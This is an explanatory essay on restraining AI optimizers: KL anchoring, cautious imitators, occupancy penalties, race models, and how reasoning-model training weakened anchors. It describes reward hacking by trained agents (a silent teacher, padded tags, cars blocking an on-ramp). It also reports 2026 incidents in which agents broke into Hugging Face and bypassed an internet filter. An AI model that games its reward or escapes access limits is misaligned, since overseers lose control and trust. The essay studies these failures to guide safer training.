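To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take every program that might describe the person and add an instruction to switch to the high-scoring plan once E has happened. This makes each program longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum on the right-hand side, so an altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The two have made identical predictions until now, so the evidence hasn't changed that ratio. Together, the altered programs have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the plan gives it, and the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

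If Δ were 100 bits (an invented figure), the system could switch to near-maximal scoring with a total KL divergence from the anchor of about 69 nats, whether the plan took ten actions or ten million.

The amount of data the imitator has seen doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by making it harder to find a new event that is also simple to describe, and simple new events never run out. For example, the trillionth step of a system's life is a new event, and "step one trillion" is a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

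These results are idealized because no computer can run Solomonoff induction. The theorem shows that a policy with a near-maximal score and low divergence exists, not that training will find it. The system must also have time to wait for a suitable event. The danger depends on the further assumption that a near-maximal score is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues support this by citing work such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's on objectives that omit some of what people value. A strict enough limit on divergence over the system's whole life would still exclude the policy, though it might also exclude most useful behaviour.

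Still, the argument is troubling because the imitator in it makes no mistakes. Its predictions are rightly uncertain in situations it has never seen, so developers can't assume that better predictive models will make the problem fade. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of taking logarithms, can make the problem worse. The only actions that then become more likely are ones that maximize the score, even if the anchor copies a trustworthy person perfectly.

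### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A small classifier rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

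The usual KL penalty on each token was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave each agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

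The reward was flawed because an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A teacher who says nothing and gets nothing back can therefore collect many half-points in the space that a warm conversation would need for a few full ones. The agents with 20 nats learned to stay silent. They also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more empty replies. The agents with 10 nats couldn't make every reply empty, but they used almost their whole budget moving towards silence.

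GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent named first won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The agents paid for the change mostly in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing costs almost nothing. This is why the total budget matters more than the average per token. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total the same, the average per token halved. By that measure the agents were now closer to Mixtral. But the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. An agent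 that takes thousands of steps could look very well anchored by its average and still have left human-like behaviour for good near the start. (Quantilizing one step at a time has a related weakness.)

Ten nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent while a student wrote things like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agents were probably further from the source of the training data than from Mixtral. They base this on plausibility rather than a count, and web text may well include blank forms and broken transcripts. If it does, Mixtral may have imitated its data faithfully, but the data did not reflect how teachers behave. In either case, the anchor failed to keep the agents behaving like a human teacher.

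Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves part of the theory untested. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximizes the score, so the result doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Both Mixtral and the training were too weak to produce the failure that the theorem describes. Models have improved a great deal since. A better predictor might assign a lower probability to a silent teacher, but a better optimizer would be more likely to find whatever simple behaviour the predictor still allowed.

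### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the system to a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator applies the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's agent to predictions of a person's actions instead of to rewards.

The imitator keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses about the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis about the clerk is that he pays the refund 70% of the time and fetches the manager 30% of the time, and another is that he pays 60% of the time, fetches the manager 39% and deletes the account 1%. The imitator then pays the refund 60% of the time, fetches the manager 30% of the time and never deletes the account. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks the clerk what to do.

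If the true description of the clerk is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than he does. Write ν for the imitator and μ for the clerk. Since ν(x) ≤ μ(x) for every action x, any policy π satisfies

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the clerk. If the clerk would never delete an account, any system with a finite divergence from the imitator will never delete one either. This closes the gap that the theorem relies on.

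A cut-off, α, determines which hypotheses are in the set. Each one's probability must be at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. If the true hypothesis had an initial probability of w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses in the set, so they disagree more and the imitator asks more often.

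In a toy example, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations at a travel agency with three fussy clients. It started with about half a million hypotheses about the employee it was copying. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, and a client needed a recommendation in three steps out of eight. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

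The theorems guarantee far less than this. In general, if you cube the imitator's probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the sum has a finite bound, so the imitator must ask less and less often. If all the hypotheses about the employee started out equally likely, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to restrict how often the imitator asks in 32,768 steps.

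Cohen and colleagues also proved in 2021 that events the person is very unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts, but the bound is extremely loose. Even in an easy case, with two possible actions, a 50% initial probability on the right hypothesis, α at 0.01 and a run of only 100 steps, the bound on a disaster's probability falls to 1% only if the person would cause it less than about once in 10^21,000 runs. The guarantee is therefore informative only about things the person would practically never do, and it weakens as runs get longer. The toy example suggests that the imitator does much better than its bounds, at least when the world is simple.

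The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed as an anchor in 2024 also depends on the true description of the person being among its hypotheses, which they admit is unrealistic in many settings. Developers would have to choose α without knowing w. Nobody had a practical way to compute the imitator at the time, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it on a language model. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. With a faithful version, they expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" from a system that sometimes has to stop and ask.

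### Limiting where a policy ends up

A system can also enter new situations through its own actions, even when each action looks ordinary. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the trained controller tends to give slightly less than the reference policy. Its doses stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

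Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. They penalize the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is the average ratio between the measures, minus one.

This is partly another way of counting total divergence. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, the states they reach can't differ by more nats than their actions do over the whole run. But the usual penalty measures the average divergence per step. The glucose simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) runs for 5,760 steps, so a difference of 0.01 nats at each step adds up to about 58 nats,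 which is enough to allow a very different outcome.

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues requires a proxy that correlates with true value in the states the reference policy visits. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and a new policy raises the proxy score by one standard deviation. If the average ratio is 2, true value rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. The guaranteed minimum change falls to 0.14 at a ratio of 5 and slightly below zero at 7. The result holds only if the new policy stays within states that the reference policy sometimes enters, because the correlation could be anything elsewhere.

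Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and without an anchor the self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramp to a highway. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Reference policy | No anchor | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
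|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did best where a small change in actions could lead to very different states. It closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward for glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic rules. A KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well for glucose (−48.9), so most of the gain there came from looking at states and not from the choice of divergence. These figures somewhat overstate what developers could achieve, because they use the best penalty weight for each method, which developers couldn't identify without knowing the true reward.

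For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy's actions don't change the prompt. They differ when an agent holds long conversations or uses tools, as many language models now do.

The occupancy penalty has its own learned component. The ratio between the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies can't be calculated directly in a complex environment, so a network called a discriminator estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the trained policies still visited states the reference policy never reached, because the discriminator had too little training to detect them. More training reduced these visits considerably. In the pandemic and glucose tasks they detected no such visits,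 but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events. So this anchor too is least reliable in unfamiliar states, where people need it most.

They also replaced the penalty with a search for the policy that does best under the worst reward function with the assumed correlation. If U is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed gain in V is

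r · E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²).

In the example with an average ratio of 2, this gives 0.9 instead of 0.63, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound was looser than necessary. The new policies did better in the worst case than the old ones. But the method needs a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown.

A weak reference policy causes a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy has a proxy score of 10, a good policy scores 14 at a distance of 2 from it, and a policy that cheats scores 30 at a distance of 4. The good policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and it beats the cheating policy only if the penalty is above 8, so no penalty lets it beat both.

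Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often a workable setting existed in four small gridworlds. When agents nearly always took the action they rated highest and distance was measured by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a workable setting existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four gridworlds. When agents chose more randomly, one existed in every run of one gridworld and in no runs of the others. Because the test covers only three policies per run and the reference policy had stopped learning early, it shows what can go wrong with a poor anchor but doesn't measure how often anchors are poor.

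Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had similar trouble with their reference policies, which were so weak that every divergence penalty they tried failed. Instead of penalizing divergence, their method has judges compare the reference policy's runs with those of the trained policy, and uses the comparisons to correct the proxy where it gave too much reward. This matched or beat the alternatives in every task, even with a random reference policy, although the judges were simulated and drew on the true reward. The method also loses the protection of an anchor, since the system has to misbehave in training before anyone can correct the proxy.

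### Human behaviour with more than human reach

Even if an anchor worked perfectly, and the system did only what a person would do, exactly as often, it might still be unsafe because it could make far more decisions. A careful professional who makes 100 decisions a day, 250 days a year, makes a million in a 40-year career. If one decision in a million leads to a serious accident, she will cause about one on average. A system with the same error rate that makes a million decisions an hour will cause about one an hour. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so the upper bound on its expected accidents is a hundred an hour.

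That comparison is unfair if people would have made the same decisions anyway. A system that replaces a large profession's decisions one for one, with the same error rate, adds no accidents. Human-likeness is then a reasonable standard, and developers already have some idea of the risk it implies. It is a weaker standard for work that nobody would have done otherwise, because all the accidents are additional.

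The anchor is weaker still when many decisions happen together. One person who moves her savings because of a rumour does little harm, but a system that moves ten million people's savings in the same second may cause a bank to fail, even though an ordinary person might make any one of those transfers. People hear rumours at different times and react differently, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. The guarantees for the cautious imitator compare one imitator with the one person it replaces, so they do not cover the combined effect of many copies.

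People also behave as they do partly because their power is limited and others can stop them. Cohen and colleagues note that, in a world largely governed by humans, most truly devastating events have less than a 1% chance. Laws, colleagues and the slowness of human action help keep that chance low, along with human character. Someone who could act thousands of times faster than any regulator might behave worse than the people in the training data, and so might an accurate imitation of her. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues assumed only that people can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes in question.

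There is also little evidence about what a person would do with that much speed and reach, since nobody has had it. A careful imitator would therefore have to leave many possibilities open, and a cautious one would ask for help. If it asked about 4% of its decisions, as at the travel agency, a system that made a million decisions an hour would send people 40,000 questions an hour. Developers would have to slow the system down until people could answer its questions, and give up much of the speed that made it worth building.

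## Whether restraint survives competition

Developers who restrain a system usually give up some performance, money or time to make it safer, a loss known as the alignment tax. A quantilizer passes over the highest-scoring plans, a KL penalty can slow learning, and a cautious imitator has to stop and ask. A developer without rivals might accept this loss willingly, but one with rivals has to consider what happens if those rivals don't accept it.

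### Who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that loosening a restraint earns a developer $10 million and raises the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone, including the developer, a total of $100 billion. The developer's expected loss rises by $5 million, so it still gains $5 million on average, but the total expected loss rises by $100 million.

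In general, loosening pays for the developer when

private gain > added risk × the developer's own loss.

In this example, the developer profits from loosening if it adds less than 0.2% risk. If we count everybody's losses, loosening is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.01%, so between those two figures the developer profits while the world as a whole loses.

The same gap appears when a developer loosens a restraint little by little. Take a quantilizer whose reference policy causes the disaster once in a million times, so that the quantilizer causes it at most 1/q times as often. Suppose each extra nat of optimization is worth 10. In the worst case, the net benefit is

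10 · ln(1/q) − (loss) · 10⁻⁶/q,

which is highest when q is the loss divided by ten million. Counting the full loss of 100,000, the best q is 0.01. A developer that counts only its own 5,000 will choose 0.0005. It bears a twentieth of the loss, so it accepts twenty times the risk.

A law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would close this gap only in theory, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth 5,000 can lose at most 5,000, whatever a court awards.

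Rivalry makes things worse when one developer gains by taking sales from another. Suppose two developers face the choice above, and the 10 that each can earn by loosening comes from the other. The table shows the first developer's expected result.

| | Rival keeps its restraint | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its restraint | 0 | −15 |
| Developer loosens | +5 | −10 |

Each developer does better by 5 if it loosens, whatever its rival does. If both therefore loosen, each ends up with −10 when both could have had 0, and everybody's expected loss rises by 200.

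### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

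Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than watching a rival win. In return, it accepts an extra risk δ in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

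s = μ / (e·n),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
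| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and it is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to make up the difference by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety only if the second team is close behind. At an enmity of 0.5, this makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge.

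In this model, dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a small μ means that the alignment tax is large compared with the differences in skill between teams. With five hostile teams and no information, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 80% to 20%. Research that reduces the alignment tax therefore lowers the risk even if the teams don't become any friendlier.

Every team in the model counts a disaster as a total loss to itself, so the danger comes from how much each team minds losing to the others, not from pushing losses onto outsiders as in the first example. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a "ratchet effect" could lead the teams into this danger, with each one reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

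The model assumes one race, one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can watch how their rivals' products behave, and governments can intervene between releases. I would trust the model's conclusions about which changes raise or lower the risk, but not its percentages.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out that natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at a rate that depends on those traits. AI systems fit this description because developers copy what worked. If a tenth of the AI services in use are loosely restrained, and their number grows by 50% a year relative to the rest, they will be the majority within six years, even without any developer deciding to be less careful.

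### When restraint sells

Competition favours whatever wins customers, which is sometimes restraint. Once further optimization starts to lower true reward, it makes the model a worse product, so the developer has a commercial reason to stop.

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, stopped early in this way when it trained the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400, because it had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. It also accepted a small alignment tax to make the model's reasoning easier to read. The model tended to mix languages, so DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one, although this slightly lowered its performance.

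Users notice mixed languages immediately, but not a disaster that happens once in ten million uses. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Until it happens, the model with the looser restraint looks better. Commercial pressure also does little when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. The recommendation service that neglected diversity and well-being, for example, might suit its advertisers very well.

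Restraints that improve the average answer will probably survive market competition, but competition gives much weaker protection against the rare disasters that make the fragility of value frightening.

### What happened to the anchor in reasoning training

KL regularization is the best publicly documented of these restraints, because some developers publish their training methods. Many of the methods published since the start of 2025 are for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. The original version of GRPO includes a KL penalty, so developers who leave it out do so deliberately.

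*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from the initial model anyway. The French company Mistral also removed the penalty when it trained its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), the model diverges substantially even with the penalty, and keeping a second copy as the reference takes more computing than Mistral thought justified.

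Other developers reached different conclusions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, and Ackermann and colleagues list several later systems.

| System | KL penalty | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Dropped | It held back the growth in the length of answers |
| Skywork-OR1 | Dropped | It kept the model too close to the reference, and progress stalled |
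| Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo | Dropped | Strong performance without it |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo | Dropped | More freedom to move away from the initial model |
| Light-R1, Logic-RL | Kept | Substantial improvement with it |
| Kimi | Kept | Stability in training |

Skywork found that the KL penalty constrained the model too much, while Mistral found that it barely constrained the model at all. Both could be right, since the penalty's effect depends on beta and on the rest of the training method.

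The reasons recorded here for removing the KL penalty are performance, stability and cost. The argument that the model diverges anyway is a poor one for safety, because the penalty is supposed to limit divergence. It is also hard to say how much performance depended on removing it. ByteDance's method raised a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 50, but the breakdown of that gain in *DAPO* attributes none of it to removing the penalty.

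GRPO has another limit on change, called clipping, which restricts how far the model can move in each round of training. Once an update has made a word more likely by a set proportion, usually 20%, training stops pushing it further in that round. But the next round starts from the updated model, so clipping doesn't limit the total change. At 20% per round, a word with a probability of 1% could approach certainty after about 26 rounds. ByteDance raised the limit to 28% to encourage exploration, which shortens this to about 19 rounds.

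### Weakening the anchor without removing it

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in its R1 models but made it very weak. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a beta of 0.001 and states that training replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. If a correct answer earns one point, that point offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of divergence. Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n runs reached only about 10 nats. Training may well stop far short of 1,000 nats, but the penalty would not be the reason.

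Replacing the reference model weakens the anchor further. DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference every 400, which divides the run into 26 periods. If an answer could at most double in probability during each period, it could still become about 67 million times as likely over the whole run. Nvidia researchers also replaced the reference in *ProRL* (2025), a method for unusually long training runs. They kept a penalty because they started from a model that could already reason, and they reset the reference when progress stalled so that the penalty would not outweigh the reward.

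By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was adjusting the strength of the KL penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that some domains benefit from a stronger penalty than others, and that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected its estimator of KL divergence. With the old one, a word that had become 1,000 times rarer than under the reference model got a correction about 1,000 times the normal size, which made training unstable. So DeepSeek worked carefully on the penalty, but its purpose was to keep training stable.

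### Checkable answers and learned rewards

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest argument for removing the KL penalty in this kind of training. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy because a learned reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. If a fixed rule can check whether an answer is correct, the check works just as well far from the reference policy, and the penalty may only hinder training.

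This argument is good but limited. The developers who dropped the KL penalty mostly replaced it with another safeguard. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing. ByteDance also cited reward hacking as its reason for scoring only the final answer. In arithmetic experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, leaving out the penalty did serious harm only when a model judged the answers. Xu and colleagues dropped the penalty while using a learned reward, but only after training the reward model to be pessimistic.

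However, making answers easy to check has drawbacks. Mistral began with about 699,000 mathematics problems and removed around 198,000 in a first round of filtering, including proofs and multi-part problems, which a rule can't easily check. ByteDance rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The sum is easy to check, but some wrong answers produce the same sum as the right one. A model that gets (2 + √5)/3 when the right answer is (3 + √5)/2 will report 10 and receive full marks.

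Training can also exploit a reward rule that makes no mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and no regularization. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving over the same period, because the model had concentrated on the questions where reward was easiest to get. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions kept rising, to 16.2%.

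The argument from checkable answers also doesn't apply to most of what people want from a powerful system. No fixed rule can check whether advice was honest or whether a business plan treated people fairly. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on mathematics and general tasks in the same stage, with a language model grading each answer to the general tasks against written criteria. In a mixed run like this, a developer has to decide which tasks need the anchor and is always tempted to class tasks as checkable.

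### What staying close preserves

Developers have a self-interested reason to keep an anchor, because training hard on one skill can damage others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an objective with beta at zero makes no reference to the original model. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the objective gives the same value to all policies that always answer correctly. Such a policy might keep the original model's range of approaches, or it might have a single stock answer to each question and be useless for anything else.

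Any positive beta breaks the tie. As beta shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed, much like the model that never swears. This policy can stay close to the original. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's average score on AIME before training. A policy that always answers it correctly needs to diverge by only ln(1/0.156), or about 1.9 nats. A model that diverges much further on such a question has changed in ways that accuracy didn't require.

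Experiments with models that handle images as well as text give some support to this. *APO* (2025) compares GRPO with and without the KL penalty. The model trained without the penalty learned faster and did better on reasoning problems, but did consistently worse on general tests. *APO* proposes varying the strength of the penalty with the difficulty of each question.

In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions about where objects are in a scene. Removing the KL penalty noticeably lowered its performance, particularly on three-dimensional tasks, so the alignment tax was negative here. A chi-squared penalty, which Huang and colleagues had recommended as safer, did worse on several tasks than either the KL penalty or no penalty. The comparison tested only one strength of the chi-squared penalty, so another might have done better.

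*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a beta of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The model still exploited the reward. It sometimes skipped its written observations, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded some answers with empty formatting tags.

The evidence is mixed. Mistral trained its model on text alone with no KL penalty, and *Magistral* reports that the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions stayed the same or improved. Forgetting may be a smaller problem for large models, or Mistral's other choices may have prevented it.

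Where the penalty preserves other abilities, developers have a reason to keep it even under competition. But they can get this benefit from a beta so small that it hardly restrains the policy. With beta at 0.01, one point of reward offsets the penalty for 100 nats of divergence, which is enough to make the policy always do something the reference policy would do once in 10⁴³ attempts. A developer could truthfully report using KL regularization and still have almost no protection against extremal Goodhart.

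### Pauses, pledges and an accord

Companies can also show restraint by delaying training or holding back a model. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

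This is close to what the race model predicts when everybody knows everybody's capability. If the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A large lead allows full precautions, and a leader with no lead takes none. (Anthropic did not go that far, since its new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.)

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning and a hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

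In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

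The first of these pauses fits the commercial argument, since an attack on another company is highly visible. The shelved release is better evidence that restraint can survive competition. The fault appeared in OpenAI's internal tests, so the company could have released the model and hoped that nobody would notice. The delay also probably hurt OpenAI competitively, because Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days. But this evidence covers only a few decisions over a few months, made under close public attention.

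Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to make restraint depend less on individual companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Armstrong and colleagues recommended roughly the same approach in 2013, when they wrote that trust between teams could let them agree on more safety than competition would otherwise allow.

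On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House to police their own AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Because companies face no penalty for breaking it, apart from any damage to their reputation, the accord doesn't otherwise change the payoffs in the two-developer table.

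All of these measures govern whether a company trains a model and when it releases one. They don't set q, beta or any other limit on how hard the finished system optimizes. A company could delay a model for six months and then release it with no such limit, or release a quantilizer on schedule. A pause does give people time to find flaws in the proxy, which reduces the error that a restraint has to guard against.

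### What an outsider could check

In the two-developer table, a developer gains 5 by loosening its restraints, whatever its rival does, so an agreement to keep restraints needs an expected penalty of more than 5 for breaking it. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must be above 20. If they catch 1%, it must be above 500, which is a tenth of the developer's loss from the disaster.

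A system's users can learn very little about its restraints. They see an answer but usually can't see how likely the system or the reference policy was to give it. Monitoring chips and electricity might reveal a large training run, but it is unlikely to reveal the KL coefficient, beta, which is a single number in a settings file. Setting beta to zero also saves some computing, as Mistral noted.

Published reports also give an incomplete account of training. *DAPO* says that the makers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training. ByteDance's first attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result scored 30 on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47, and the researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left something important out of its report. If specialists with plenty of computing can't reconstruct a training run from its report, a regulator probably can't use the report to confirm a claim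 about the run's restraints.

An inspector inside the company, with access to both the trained model and the reference policy, could measure the KL divergence directly by drawing answers from the trained model and averaging ln(π/π₀) over them. If this logarithm varies by about 1 nat between answers, 10,000 answers will give the average to within about 0.01 nats. But if the model does something disastrous once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that adds only about 0.0007 nats, which is too little for the inspector to detect.

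She could look for disasters directly instead. If she sees none in N answers, she can be 95% confident that their probability is below about 3/N. To show that it is below one in a million, she would need about 3 million answers and a reliable way to check each one for disaster.

Quantilizers have an advantage here because their guarantee comes from the procedure. With Sriraman and Block's version, an inspector can read the code and confirm that no answer can become much more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, without finding the dangerous answers. The inspector would still need to know that the company runs the same code for its customers. If the limit is instead trained into a network's weights, there is no comparable code to inspect.

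She would also have to insist on one fixed reference policy. If a company replaces its reference every 400 steps, its model can pass every test of closeness to the latest reference and still end up very far from where it started. The limit would also have to cover the whole product. If a customer draws 1,000 answers from a restrained model and keeps the one that scores best on his own measure, he adds as much as 5.9 nats of optimization that the developer never sees.

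The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do much of this work if the companies gave them the training settings, the original reference policy and the code that selects answers. The evaluators would also learn how capable each company's systems are. In the race model, once each team knows its own capability, telling it the other teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Evaluators therefore have a clearer case for publishing their findings about restraints than their findings about capabilities.
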